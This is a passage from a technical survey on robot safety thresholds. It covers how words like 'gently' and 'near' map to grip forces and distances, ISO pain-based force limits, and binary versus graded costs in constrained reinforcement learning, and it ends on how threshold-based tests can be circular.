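| "lightly" | no | 14.5 N | 40.8 N | 61% |
| "forcefully" | no | 18.1 N | 49.7 N | 64% |
| "firmly", "tightly" | yes | 32.4 N | 62.7 N | 86% |

The researchers conclude that the new words produce intermediate forces that fit their meanings, and that the policy can generalise to some extent. The order is partly sensible, since "lightly" produced less force than "forcefully". But "forcefully" normally suggests at least as much force as "firmly", and it produced little more than half as much.

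The size of the forces is a bigger problem. Most people would probably use "lightly" and "gently" almost interchangeably for picking up a carton of milk, but the policy squeezed about four times as hard for "lightly" as for "gently". Its peak force for "lightly" was higher than its average force for "firmly". Claude Haiku tended to give neighbouring intensity words the same number, but this policy used similar forces for two opposites, with "forcefully" producing only 25 per cent more force than "lightly".

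One possible explanation is that the policy couldn't interpret the new words. It had learned only two levels of force, and an uncertain policy could easily end up between them. If it had used its firm grip in 38 per cent of trials and its gentle grip in the rest, the average would also be 14.5 N. That mixture would peak at about 31 N, not 40.8 N, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the published averages don't show whether a typical "lightly" grip was close to 14.5 N or whether some were 4 N and others 30 N, and for a fragile object the strongest grip matters more than the average.

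Two other versions of the policy, which received touch information in different forms, separated the new words even less. One used 9.5 N for "lightly" and 11.0 N for "forcefully", and the other used 10.6 N and 11.8 N. "Lightly" produced less force each time, which is some evidence that the policies learned part of the words' meaning from their earlier training on language. But a gap of 1.2 N is of little practical use when "gently" and "firmly" are 27 N apart.

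Six months later, the same group reprinted the main results in *Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and cautioned that the test describes the relationship between language and force but "does not calibrate absolute force magnitudes". A designer who wants to use such a policy around fragile objects should therefore limit the force separately or reject words that weren't in the training data.

### The same word on different objects

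Tacinf extends the work to a real robot arm. The researchers trained policies entirely on simulated recordings, again with firm and gentle versions of each task. They then had the arm pick up a box of Vitasoy (a soy drink), a Coca-Cola and a cookie. The table shows the average grip force for the policy with the highest success rate.

| Object | Simulation, firm | Simulation, gentle | Real robot, firm | Real robot, gentle |
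|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitasoy | 25.3 N | 9.0 N | 19.7 N | 13.2 N |
| Coca-Cola | 7.7 N | 4.5 N | 8.0 N | 6.4 N |
| Cookie | 24.5 N | 7.5 N | 6.9 N | 6.3 N |

On the real robot, a gentle grip on the Vitasoy was stronger than a firm grip on the Coca-Cola. This may not be a mistake, because a heavy or slippery object needs more force. "Gently" here is relative to other ways of gripping the same object. Wu and colleagues similarly describe their aim as keeping the force levels separate and in the right order.

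For all three objects and all four policies with published force measurements, firm instructions produced more force than gentle ones, both in simulation and on the robot. The amounts of force transferred less reliably from simulation to the robot. In simulation, the policy in the table used 17 N more for a firm grip on the cookie than for a gentle one, but on the robot the difference was only 0.6 N. Some of this discrepancy may be measurement error. The researchers warn that readings from a single fingertip sensor aren't precise, and they use the real forces only to compare trends.

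They also left the force words out of tasks that need a lot of force anyway, such as wiping a blackboard. That avoids training the robot to wipe too weakly, but it also leaves the policy without an example of "wipe gently", which someone might say about a laptop screen.

### How far people agree

The labels in these datasets come from gripper settings, so they can't show what people mean by the words. In *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025) collected force data from people instead. Their motivating example is a physical therapist who tells a patient "I will lift your leg gently". The patient may not know how gentle that is until the therapist starts to lift.

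Ten people aged 21 to 32 did two tasks with a robot arm. In the first, they read 42 phrases, such as "quickly right and down", and moved the end of the arm as each phrase suggested while a sensor recorded the force. In the second, they held on while the arm pushed in a random direction with 0.5 to 15 newtons for 1 to 4 seconds, and then described the movement using a fixed list of 18 directions and 12 modifiers. The list includes "softly", "lightly" and "harshly", but not "gently".

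Tejwani and colleagues write that one description, such as "gently left", could correspond to "remarkably different force profiles across users". This fits the earlier findings on distance, where people disagreed about how close is too close. But the researchers don't report how large the differences were, and their study wasn't designed to measure them. Each person received six basic directions and then a random selection of phrases, which limits direct comparisons between people.

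The researchers also rescaled the forces to remove differences in people's strength. Suppose one person's pushes range from 2 to 10 N and another's from 5 to 40 N. If each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both people's weakest pushes become 0, although one is two and a half times as strong as the other. This helps a model learn that "softly" means less force than "harshly", but it discards the values in newtons, which are needed to set a safety limit. To measure how much people agree, researchers would have to give everyone the same phrases and keep the original forces.

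The model converts phrases and force recordings into a shared set of 16 numbers, so that a phrase and a matching push are close together. This lets it translate phrases into forces and forces into phrases. In tests on new recordings, the best version chose modifiers with an average similarity of 0.58 to the person's own, where 1 means identical. Other software calculated the similarity from word meanings, so a near-synonym earned partial credit.

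One version accepts ordinary sentences by matching them to the closest phrase on the list, so it might match a request containing "gently" to "softly" or "lightly" before the model sets a force. This substitution may be harmless here, but in the Tabero policy it could quadruple the grip force.

The duration of a push matters as well as its strength. A push of 2 N for 4 seconds and one of 8 N for 1 second have the same impulse (force added up over time), though few people would call both soft. A simple comparison model that used only the final impulse reproduced people's forces much less accurately than the models that used the whole recording. A designer who replaces "gently" with a single peak force also loses some of the information about how the force changes over time.

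### Choosing stiffness from a picture

A robot can also adjust its behaviour to the scene without anyone saying "gently". *SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot whose vision-language model examines a camera image and fills in fields such as the task, the main object, whether that object is fragile and whether a person is present. Software then finds the most similar of 16 stored scenarios and copies its settings, which are a stiffness and a damping value for each of 14 arm joints and one of three speeds. If no scenario is similar enough, or two are almost equally similar, the robot uses a cautious default.

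The stiffness K_p determines how hard a joint pushes when something holds it away from its planned angle:

torque = K_p × (planned angle − actual angle) + damping + gravity compensation

The stored values of K_p range from 10 to 60. In the usual unit of newton-metres per radian, this means that an arm blocked 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its planned angle pushes with a torque of 6 N·m at the stiffest setting and 1 N·m at the softest. At a point 40 cm from the joint, the force is 15 N or 2.5 N. If the planned angle is 0.5 radians past the obstacle, even the softest setting produces 12.5 N at that point. Low stiffness therefore reduces the force produced by a given position error but does not set a maximum force.

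As with a short list of permitted values, engineers can test all 16 groups of settings in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues did so and discarded scenarios that caused excessive force. But the form has only two options for fragility, so a glass cup and an egg would both be "fragile", although they need different grips. The researchers suggest estimating properties such as hardness, weight and friction instead.

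The robot adjusted its settings correctly in all six tabletop tasks, for example by wiping more slowly and softly when a hand appeared. It also chose softer settings when handing over a pin, which wasn't in the database. But the researchers defined success as making the right kind of adjustment and didn't report the contact forces in these tests, so the results don't show whether the robot became soft enough near people. The adjustment could also take up to 1.4 seconds, which is too long to help if someone suddenly reaches into the robot's path.

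### Limits based on pain

Standards for factory robots instead set limits according to which part of the body a robot might touch. ISO/TS 15066 uses this method, permitting contact but limiting its force. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes the method as a requirement and lists pain thresholds for 29 body regions in an annex that serves as guidance.

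The limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part in place or only knocks it aside. For clamping, ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum of 65 N for the face, 110 N for the abdomen, and 140 N for the chest or the hand. For a brief impact, it doubles the abdomen limit to 220 N and the chest and hand limits to 280 N.

Engineers can convert an impact limit into a speed. If they treat the body part as a spring, the energy of the collision equals the energy stored in the spring at the force limit:

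½ m v² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(m k)

Here m is the effective mass in the collision and k is the stiffness of the body part. The specification uses 25 N per millimetre for the chest and 10 for the abdomen. With an effective mass of 4 kg, the robot may move at up to 0.89 m per second where it could hit the chest and 1.1 m per second where it could hit the abdomen. The abdomen has the lower force limit but allows a higher speed because it is softer.

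A force limit alone doesn't protect against sharp edges. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 10 N per square centimetre when spread over 5 square centimetres, but 250 N per square centimetre at a corner of 0.2 square centimetres. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that ISO 10218-2:2025 therefore has pressure limits for sharp-edged contact as well as force limits for large contact areas.

These numbers have a much better basis than a gripper setting labeled "gently". DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how researchers searched the literature and databases for injuries and worked with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds, using slow pressure from a small angular plunger. Someone still had to decide how much pain is too much. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, describes newer experiments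 that distinguish the point where pain begins from the most pain a person can tolerate, and that measure the effect of contact area. The limits may change, since DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new standard on biomechanical thresholds that has been in preparation since June 2025.

A force below the pain limit isn't necessarily gentle. The clamping limit for a hand, 140 N, is about the weight of 14 kg. Someone who asks a robot to take their hand gently almost certainly wants far less force, and the robot's target force in the study by Tejwani and colleagues never exceeded 15 N. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover the therapist's example, because its scope excludes medical uses and "healthcare of a person" (ISO, 2025).

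The limits also don't protect objects. Lee and Lim set their hand to break an egg at 1 N per finger, less than a hundredth of the clamping limit for a human hand. A robot could comply with every limit in the table and still break the eggs it picked up. For fragile objects, Mahmoud and colleagues capped the stiffness so that contact forces would stay below published pain thresholds. That protects the person who receives the object, but an egg can break at forces too low to cause pain.

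A grip suited to the egg doesn't protect the person. A robot can hold an egg with 0.4 N per finger while its arm swings into someone's chest at 2 m per second. A robot that hands over eggs needs a grip limit based on tests on eggs and a separate arm speed limit based on data on people.

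## Binary and graded costs

An engineer who has settled on a limit such as 0.4 newtons or 0.5 metres can write it straight into a safety filter. To use the limit in training, the engineer also has to decide how to score each breach, because the training algorithm compares thousands of attempts at a task and many of them break the rule. A binary cost gives every unsafe step a 1. A graded cost gives a larger number to a step that brings the robot within 5 cm of a person than to one that brings it only within 45 cm.

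### The constrained training problem

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. To include safety, Tomilin and colleagues use the standard formulation:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost at that step, and d is the budget. E is the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. When Tomilin and colleagues test a finished policy, they leave out the discount and average the total cost over 128 episodes.

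*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the shared structure of costs and rewards as one reason for this formulation's popularity. The survey allows any cost from 0 to 1 at each step, so binary and graded costs both fit.

A simpler method is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues tried this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) on a simulated humanoid that had to squat without going below 0.4 m. With the right multiple, this method was about as safe and successful as their constrained method. But the right multiple varied a lot between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

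Many constrained algorithms adjust the weight on the cost, λ, during training. They maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the average cost is above the budget d and lowering it when the average falls below d. The designer chooses d instead of λ, which is easier if d has a clear meaning.

With a binary cost and no discount, the budget d is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. A budget of 25 allows 2.5 seconds of violation if the robot takes ten steps a second, but half a second if it takes fifty. With a graded cost measured in metres, the same budget allows 50 steps half a metre inside the limit, or 2,500 steps one centimetre inside it.

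The CRAX training tasks include both binary and graded costs. The cost for speeding is binary, while the cost for rising above a height limit grows with the robot's height. The budget is 25 in both cases, so "safe" means a limited number of speeding steps in one task and a limited sum of excess heights in another.

The budget also applies only to the average. If nine episodes have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 250, the average is exactly 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a limit on the expected total does not guarantee that any particular run stays within it.

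### One near miss or ten small shortfalls

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and can take either of two paths. On path A, it spends one step at 0.05 m from a person. On path B, it spends ten steps at 0.45 m. On every other step of both paths, it is well over 0.5 m from anyone.

The shortfall is the required 0.5 m minus the actual distance, so it is 0.45 m for the one bad step on path A and 0.05 m for each of the ten on path B.

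| Cost at each step | Path A | Path B | Path with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 10 | A |
| Shortfall | 0.45 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | A, narrowly |
| Squared shortfall | 0.2025 | 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025 | B |

The robot's positions and the threshold are the same in every row. With a binary cost, a training algorithm would favour the path that almost touches the person. With a squared shortfall, that path is about eight times as bad as the other.

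The right choice depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent, and "keep away from people" does not specify this. If people find a lingering robot unpleasant, the number of steps matters and path B may well be worse. If the danger is that the person might suddenly move, a gap of 5 cm leaves the robot almost no time to stop, so the squared shortfall is the more accurate measure.

Changing the threshold can also reverse the ranking. Path A has the higher cost at low thresholds, but path B overtakes it when the threshold rises past 0.45 m with a binary cost, about 0.49 m with the plain shortfall and about 0.64 m with the squared shortfall. The three users of the workshop robot put the threshold for "near" at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m, so under any of these costs they would disagree about which path is safer.

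A graded cost reduces the effect of small errors in the threshold but doesn't remove it. The binary cost of path B jumps from 0 to 10 at a threshold of 0.45 m. With the plain shortfall, path A is slightly worse at 0.49 m (0.44 against 0.40) and path B is slightly worse at 0.50 m.

### Scoring a path by its worst moment

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, scores a path by its worst moment rather than by the total cost of its steps. Its rules contain words like "always" and "eventually", as in "always keep at least 0.5 m from the person, and eventually reach the shelf".

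The usual true-or-false reading only determines whether a path follows the rule. A second reading, called robustness, also measures by how much. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out the two side by side. For a measured value v and a threshold ε, the main definitions of robustness are:

- "v is at least ε" scores v − ε.
- "v is at most ε" scores ε − v.
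- "A and B" gets the smaller of the two scores, and "A or B" the larger.

"Always A" gets the smallest score that A has at any time, and "eventually A" gets the largest. As *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains, a positive score means that the path follows the rule, a negative score means that it breaks the rule, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the score shows how far the path is from the boundary between following the rule and breaking it.

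Path A has a robustness of −0.45 m and path B has a robustness of −0.05 m, so path A is worse. A path that never comes closer than 0.7 m has a robustness of 0.2 m. Unlike a degree of truth between 0 and 1, robustness is measured in metres, so an engineer can read this value directly as a safety margin of 20 cm.

As in the navigation filter by Feng and colleagues, the choice of units affects the score when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m away and arrive within 60 seconds, and it stays 0.7 m away and arrives after 50. It scores 0.2 for distance and 10 for time. The combined score is the smaller of the two, 0.2, so it depends only on distance. If the engineer measures distance in centimetres, the scores are 20 and 10, and the combined score depends only on time.

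Scoring by the worst moment also ignores duration. A robot that spent an hour at 0.45 m would score −0.05, the same as on path B. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, show why this matters for a self-driving car that must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two possible paths cross the lane boundary by the same distance, but only one returns to the lane. Ordinary robustness gives both the same score for lane keeping.

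Their solution adds a term for how long the violation continues. In simplified form, the size of a violation is:

depth + w × (further steps in violation / steps in the plan)

In a plan of 100 steps, path A scores 0.45 and path B scores 0.05 + 0.09w, because path B's violation continues for nine steps after the first. Path B is worse when w exceeds about 4.4. Halder and colleagues regard w as easy to tune, since a small value favours shallow violations and a large one favours short ones. But someone still has to decide how many centimetres of depth should count the same as one second of duration.

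They also warn against averaging across rules. In their example, a path breaks one rule by 100 and satisfies another by 0.1, and one averaging method scores it −50, which understates the violation by half.

*SafeDojo* defines cost as the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, a compromise between the total over all steps and the single highest value. Longer exposure to risk therefore raises the cost only up to 16 steps. A path with 16 steps at a probability of 0.3 and no other risk has a cost of 0.3, and so does a path with 160 such steps.

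### ShieldVLA and its five questions

All of these formulas need a measured distance, speed or force, which a robot that learns from camera images may not have. *ShieldVLA* describes how to get a graded cost from images using a vision-language model and a rubric, which is a list of questions with a scale for each answer.

The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores each question from 0 to 1 based on a frame from the robot's camera. The software multiplies each score by a weight the researchers chose by hand, then adds the results. The table shows the questions for a small wheeled robot, with invented scores for a single frame.

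| Question | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Is there contact, or about to be? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Could part of an obstacle be out of view? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total, out of 19 | | | 7.8 |

The rubric defines some of the scores. For closeness, 0.3 is a "comfortable navigation distance", 0.6 is "close", and 1 means the robot is about to touch the obstacle. Asking the model separate questions, rather than asking it once to rate the danger, makes its mistakes with such words easier to find.

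A total of 7.8 doesn't yet show whether the frame is safe. To find out where "unsafe" begins, the researchers use one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened in it. They copy this label to every frame of the episode and fit a curve to the totals, written ρ:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aρ + b))

margin = −(aρ + b)

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −5. The frame with a total of 7.8 has a margin of 1.1, so it counts as safe, and a frame with a total of 14 has a margin of −2. The margin is zero at a total of 10, where the fitted probability is one half. The fit derives this threshold from the labels.

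The episode label therefore determines what "unsafe" means. For the wheeled robot, a contact sensor in the simulator sets the label, so the margin describes how much a frame resembles those from episodes with a collision. If a person instead marked an episode as unsafe whenever the robot came within half a metre of something, the same questions and scores would probably produce a stricter threshold.

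Copying the label to every frame also makes the fit less precise. In an episode of 100 frames with one collision at the end, the early frames count as unsafe even if the robot was still across the room. The researchers tested how well the totals separated safe from unsafe frames before contact, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.51 with the five questions and rose to 0.61, which is still weak, after a larger model proposed two more.

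A network called the safety critic learns from this margin to estimate the worst margin the robot will face even if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If a robot has a margin of 1.1 but can no longer avoid a margin of −0.3, its value is −0.3, ignoring the discount. The policy learns only from the reward where the critic's estimate is above a small cutoff, and only to become safer elsewhere, so ShieldVLA doesn't trade reward against cost at every step.

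On five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's average cost was 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate, which counts only runs that reach the goal without a violation, was 13 percentage points higher. To see how much the graded margin contributed, the researchers replaced it with a binary signal, +1 when safe and −5 on collision, and kept the critic and the cutoff rule.

| Task | Success, binary | Success, graded | Cost, binary | Cost, graded |
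|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, reach a ball | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, go to a place | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetch an object | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reach past a cylinder | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The researchers conclude that the binary signal makes task performance collapse on three of the four tasks, but their figures support this for only two, the wheeled robot and the robot arm. The graded signal also more than doubled the cost on both. In the task of fetching objects, the binary signal had a higher success rate and a higher cost. In the task of going to a place, the differences are about as small as the variation between repeated training runs.

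Success and cost can rise together because they measure different things. The researchers suggest that the robot trained with the binary signal was too cautious because its critic had no information about danger away from the point of collision. A robot that hangs back rarely breaks a rule, but it also rarely reaches the ball. With the graded signal, more episodes were perfect, but the imperfect ones must have contained more violations.

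The evaluation used a binary cost, which makes it hard to judge how serious those extra violations were. The wheeled robot got a cost of 1 for each tenth of a second it spent within 0.6 m of the obstacle, so a cost of 6.90 means about 0.7 seconds per episode. The total doesn't show whether the robot barely crossed the line, as in path B, or went far inside, as in path A.

The comparison also changed several things at once. The binary signal recorded actual collisions in the simulator, while the graded signal came from a model's judgment of images and covered closeness, heading and room to manoeuvre. A fairer test would derive both signals from the same measured distance, one as a yes or no and the other as a margin.

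Another test suggests that the graded signal needs the right training method. When the researchers kept the rubric and the critic for the wheeled robot but used an ordinary penalty at every step, success fell from 54 to 33 per cent, about the same as with the binary signal, and the cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

### Fewer catastrophes without early warning

A score for every frame could in principle warn a robot before it hits something. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested this idea in simulated driving and found that safety improved in one setting, but found no evidence that the warning caused the improvement.

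The researchers used CLIP, a vision-language model, to compare images with four sentences about good driving and four about danger, such as "the car is too close to another vehicle and unsafe". A good match with the sentences about good driving added a bonus of up to 0.1 to the reward at each step. The average match with the sentences about danger went into the formula that adjusts λ. CLIP's scores did not change the simulator's own cost, which arises when the car crashes or leaves the road.

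The baseline for this method was the same algorithm without CLIP. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget of 25.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, drive to a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

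On MetaDrive Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the reduction was 12.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 21.8), and nine of the ten pairs of training runs improved. On Easy, catastrophes more than doubled. The researchers couldn't explain why, and three runs are too few to be sure of the effect. They detected no difference in the other two settings.

The danger score had little influence through λ. Across 8,572 rounds of training from 189 runs, the score never shifted the formula by more than 0.005, while the typical gap between the cost and the budget was 15.2. Recalculating the training records without the score changed λ by at most 0.00036. Better image recognition wouldn't have solved this, because the formula averages the score over a round of 20,000 steps. Even a perfect warning one second before each crash would lose its timing.

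The researchers also used a simulated racing car to check whether the scores rose before a collision. For each moment without contact, they asked whether a crash followed within the next 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds). A useful warning would score above 0.5 on the same kind of measure as before. All 96 results for the CLIP scores were between 0.15 and 0.50, so if anything the danger score was lower before a crash. Counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted crashes better, at 0.51 to 0.61. The researchers didn't repeat this test on MetaDrive, so early warning there is possible but unsupported.

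Part of the improvement on Hard may come from cars driving less. With CLIP, 29 per cent of episodes had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5 per cent without it. A low cost can be very misleading, as with the racing car, where no policy completed any of the track's seven stages and the cost across methods rose almost exactly in line with the distance driven.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The researchers trained a second set of policies with the same settings, and its catastrophe rate on Hard differed from the first set's by 8.2 points, and by 11.5 points on the four random seeds the two sets shared.

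The exact wording of the sentences seemed to matter little. On Hard, the catastrophe rate was 22.2 per cent with just "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", and 20.4 per cent with detailed descriptions of lanes and collisions. All three versions raised the rate on Easy. These results would be surprising if the benefit came from recognising particular dangers, but they don't rule that out.

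### Arguments for binary costs

A cost is easier to check when it is calculated from measured quantities, and this matters more than whether it is binary or graded. If the log shows the robot's distance from the nearest person at every step, anyone can count the steps below 0.5 m and get the same total. A shortfall in metres is just as easy to recalculate. Repeating the calculation for ShieldVLA would require the same model, prompt, weights and fitted curve. Even a yes or no from a vision-language model is harder to recalculate than a count of logged distances.

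With binary costs, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode can't be greater than the average number of unsafe steps. Mestres and colleagues use this fact to turn a limit on cost into a limit on probability. If the average is 0.05 unsafe steps, for example, at most 5 per cent of episodes contain a violation. An average shortfall of 0.05 m gives no such guarantee, because the robot could go one centimetre inside the limit for five steps in every episode. The guarantee is only useful for small budgets, since a budget of 25 steps would allow a violation in every episode.

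Another argument is that a graded cost makes small violations cheap. Suppose the robot can shorten its route by passing closer to people, and gains 0.2 in reward per step for each metre it goes inside the 0.5 m limit. If λ is 1 and the cost is the squared shortfall s², the robot's net gain is

0.2s − s²

which is greatest at s = 0.1. The robot will pass at 0.4 m every time, so the designer's 0.5 m has in effect become 0.4 m. With a binary cost and the same λ, going inside the limit costs 1 and gains at most 0.1, so the robot stays out.

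However, a binary cost is the same for severe violations as for slight ones. If λ falls to 0.05, the robot can gain 0.1 by going all the way to the person and lose only 0.05. Once inside the limit, it has no incentive to stop at 0.4 m. A binary cost therefore prevents the trade only while λ is high enough, and when it fails, the violation can be severe. A plain shortfall avoids the automatic drift to 0.4 m because its cost rises at a steady rate from the first centimetre.

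### Arguments for graded costs

The main argument for graded costs is that they give the learning algorithm more information. If the cost is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise, a robot that misses a person by 1 mm gets the same feedback as one that stays a metre away. Mestres and colleagues found that training tended to stall when they used a single yes or no for whether a whole episode was safe, possibly because the signal was sparse. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) similarly notes that, with temporal-logic rules, a reward that arrives only at the end can make learning slow or unstable.

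A binary cost can also give advance warning if it is based on distance instead of contact. If the cost becomes 1 when the robot is 0.5 m from a person, the warning comes half a metre before contact. A graded cost that measures the shortfall below 0.5 m gives no earlier warning, because it is also 0 outside the limit. Only a margin that keeps growing outside the limit, such as robustness or ShieldVLA's score, distinguishes 0.6 m from 2 m.

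The algorithm can also derive a graded warning from a binary cost. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) note in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* that standard cost critics already propagate a violation back to the states that led to it. Their method converts every cost to a yes or no and trains a network to predict how soon the next violation will occur. The target value for a state is γ raised to the number of steps before that violation, averaged over possible futures. With γ = 0.9, if a collision is certain, the value is 0.12 at 20 steps before it and 0.59 at 5 steps.

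This works only after the robot has broken the rule often enough to learn the pattern, which is acceptable in a simulator but not beside a person. Reducing the cost to a yes or no also discards how severe the violation was. Simsir and colleagues therefore keep the original costs, with their sizes, for checking the budget. In ten simulated tasks, their method had far fewer violations than a version trained on reward alone, but this comparison doesn't show whether a binary or a graded cost is better.

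Sometimes the only feedback is that a supervisor pressed the stop button. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads this signal over the steps before it. After each step, a model predicts the episode's total cost, and the step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.4 and then 1, the three steps get costs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The algorithm then gets feedback at every step, and the same limit on total cost still applies if the step costs add up to the original 1. The supervisor's judgment about when to press the button still determines what counts as unsafe.

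### Combining the two

Mestres and colleagues keep the binary count but add a small graded term for safe states. Suppose an episode has 500 steps and the designer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any violation. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives 0.0001. An unsafe step has a cost of 0.9999. A safe step has a cost of 0 at the edge of the safe region, falling towards −0.0001 as the robot moves farther inside. The average total cost must not exceed zero. Staying well inside the safe region can lower the total by at most 0.05 per episode, which is too little to offset frequent violations. Without a discount, any policy that meets this constraint also meets the 5 per cent limit. The researchers used a discount in their experiments because it worked better, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

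Halder and colleagues instead rank the rules by priority and give each one as many levels of violation as it needs. For the car that has to pass a broken-down vehicle, avoiding a collision comes first and has a binary cost. Making progress comes next, with six levels of violation, and staying in the lane comes last, with three. The planner compares paths on the most important rule and moves to the next one only if they are tied, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision.

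The levels are necessary because exact costs would almost never tie. If two paths had costs of 3.005 and 3.006 for the first rule, the planner would choose the one with 3.005 even if it broke the second rule fifty times as badly. Levels also let a designer treat 0.5 and 1 km/h over the speed limit as equivalent and 10 km/h as much worse. But six levels of violation need five thresholds besides the one where violation begins, and the boundary of "slightly too fast" is no sharper than that of "too fast".

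## How a threshold can be wrong while every test passes

Every cost and filter described so far compares a measurement with a threshold, and engineers often test them by counting violations of that same threshold. Suppose the designer of the workshop robot sets the limit for "near" at 0.5 m. The filter works perfectly, and the robot makes a thousand passes at exactly 0.5 m, so the log contains no violations. But one of the three users calls the robot "near" until it is 0.9 m away, so by that user's definition the robot broke the rule on every pass.

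The log would look the same whatever limit the designer chose:

| Distance the filter enforces | Violations in the log | Users who would call the robot near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.9 m | 0 | none |

Testing a robot by counting violations of the threshold it enforces is circular. The count is useful for finding a filter that fails to enforce the threshold, but it can't show that the threshold itself is wrong. To check that, the designer needs a standard that doesn't depend on the robot's threshold, such as physical contact, a region marked in advance, or people's own judgments.

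Asking a few people can miss the problem too. If a third of users have the 0.9 m threshold, a designer who asks three colleagues has about a 30 per cent chance of asking nobody who has it.

### What researchers scored their robots against

Some of the best scores in this literature are at least partly circular. For example, Brunke and colleagues reported zero violations for their full filter, which they fairly describe as showing that the filter can handle the constraints their system generates. Their separate list of correct constraints tests whether the system forbids the right kind of region, but not how far that region should extend, because an entry such as "laptop, above" has no width.

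The same problem applies to the 100 per cent safety scores that Feng and colleagues report, but how much it matters depends on the instruction. The threshold for "avoid the pool" is hard to get wrong because anyone can see the pool's edge, whereas "stay away from chairs" depends entirely on the size of the buffer.

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) checked the regions their robot was told to avoid against an independent standard. The robot receives an instruction such as "Avoid the free weights area". A vision-language model draws boxes around the matching objects in the camera image, and software projects the boxes onto the floor. The researchers compared the resulting region with the true one from the simulator.

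In a home gym, the region for "floormat and weights" was 0.83 times the true area, so it must have missed at least 17 per cent of the forbidden floor. The region for "exercise station" was 4.04 times the true area and covered most of the room. A robot that stayed out of whichever region it was given would have recorded no violations.

The simulator's region is open to dispute, since someone who says "exercise station" may well mean more than the mat and the weights. It also ends at the edges of the objects, so the comparison doesn't test how far "away from" should reach. A poor match doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In the two simulated scenes where the researchers tested its driving, the robot stayed out of the true region even though its regions overlapped poorly with the true ones. The researchers explain that the parts its regions missed were mostly far from the robot.

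Contact is a simpler standard. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports tests of a filter that steers a robot arm away from an obstacle named in words. In a grabbing task, the arm touched a harmless object 74 per cent of the time and the forbidden one 26 per cent of the time. In a wiping task, the figures were 56 per cent for the harmless object and 38 per cent for the forbidden one. These scores look much worse than zero violations, but nobody had to choose a distance to obtain them. They can't show whether the arm came too near without touching.

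Researchers can also use safety rules to evaluate robots that don't enforce them. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) monitored seven robot policies on 90 simulated tasks, using rules such as "keep a stable grasp until release". No filter guaranteed the policies a perfect score, so a low violation rate is informative. But the researchers still had to decide how much an object may move in the gripper before the grasp stops being "stable", and a poor choice would affect every policy's score.

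### Six kinds of error

A designer can set a threshold on the wrong quantity. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) had an industrial robot drive past people walking across a laboratory. The robot either came towards them or overtook them, and they rated their comfort from 1 to 7. Average comfort was lower when the robot overtook them, at every planned distance and speed. Comfort also generally fell as the robot's speed rose. A rule based only on distance would treat all passes at the same distance alike.

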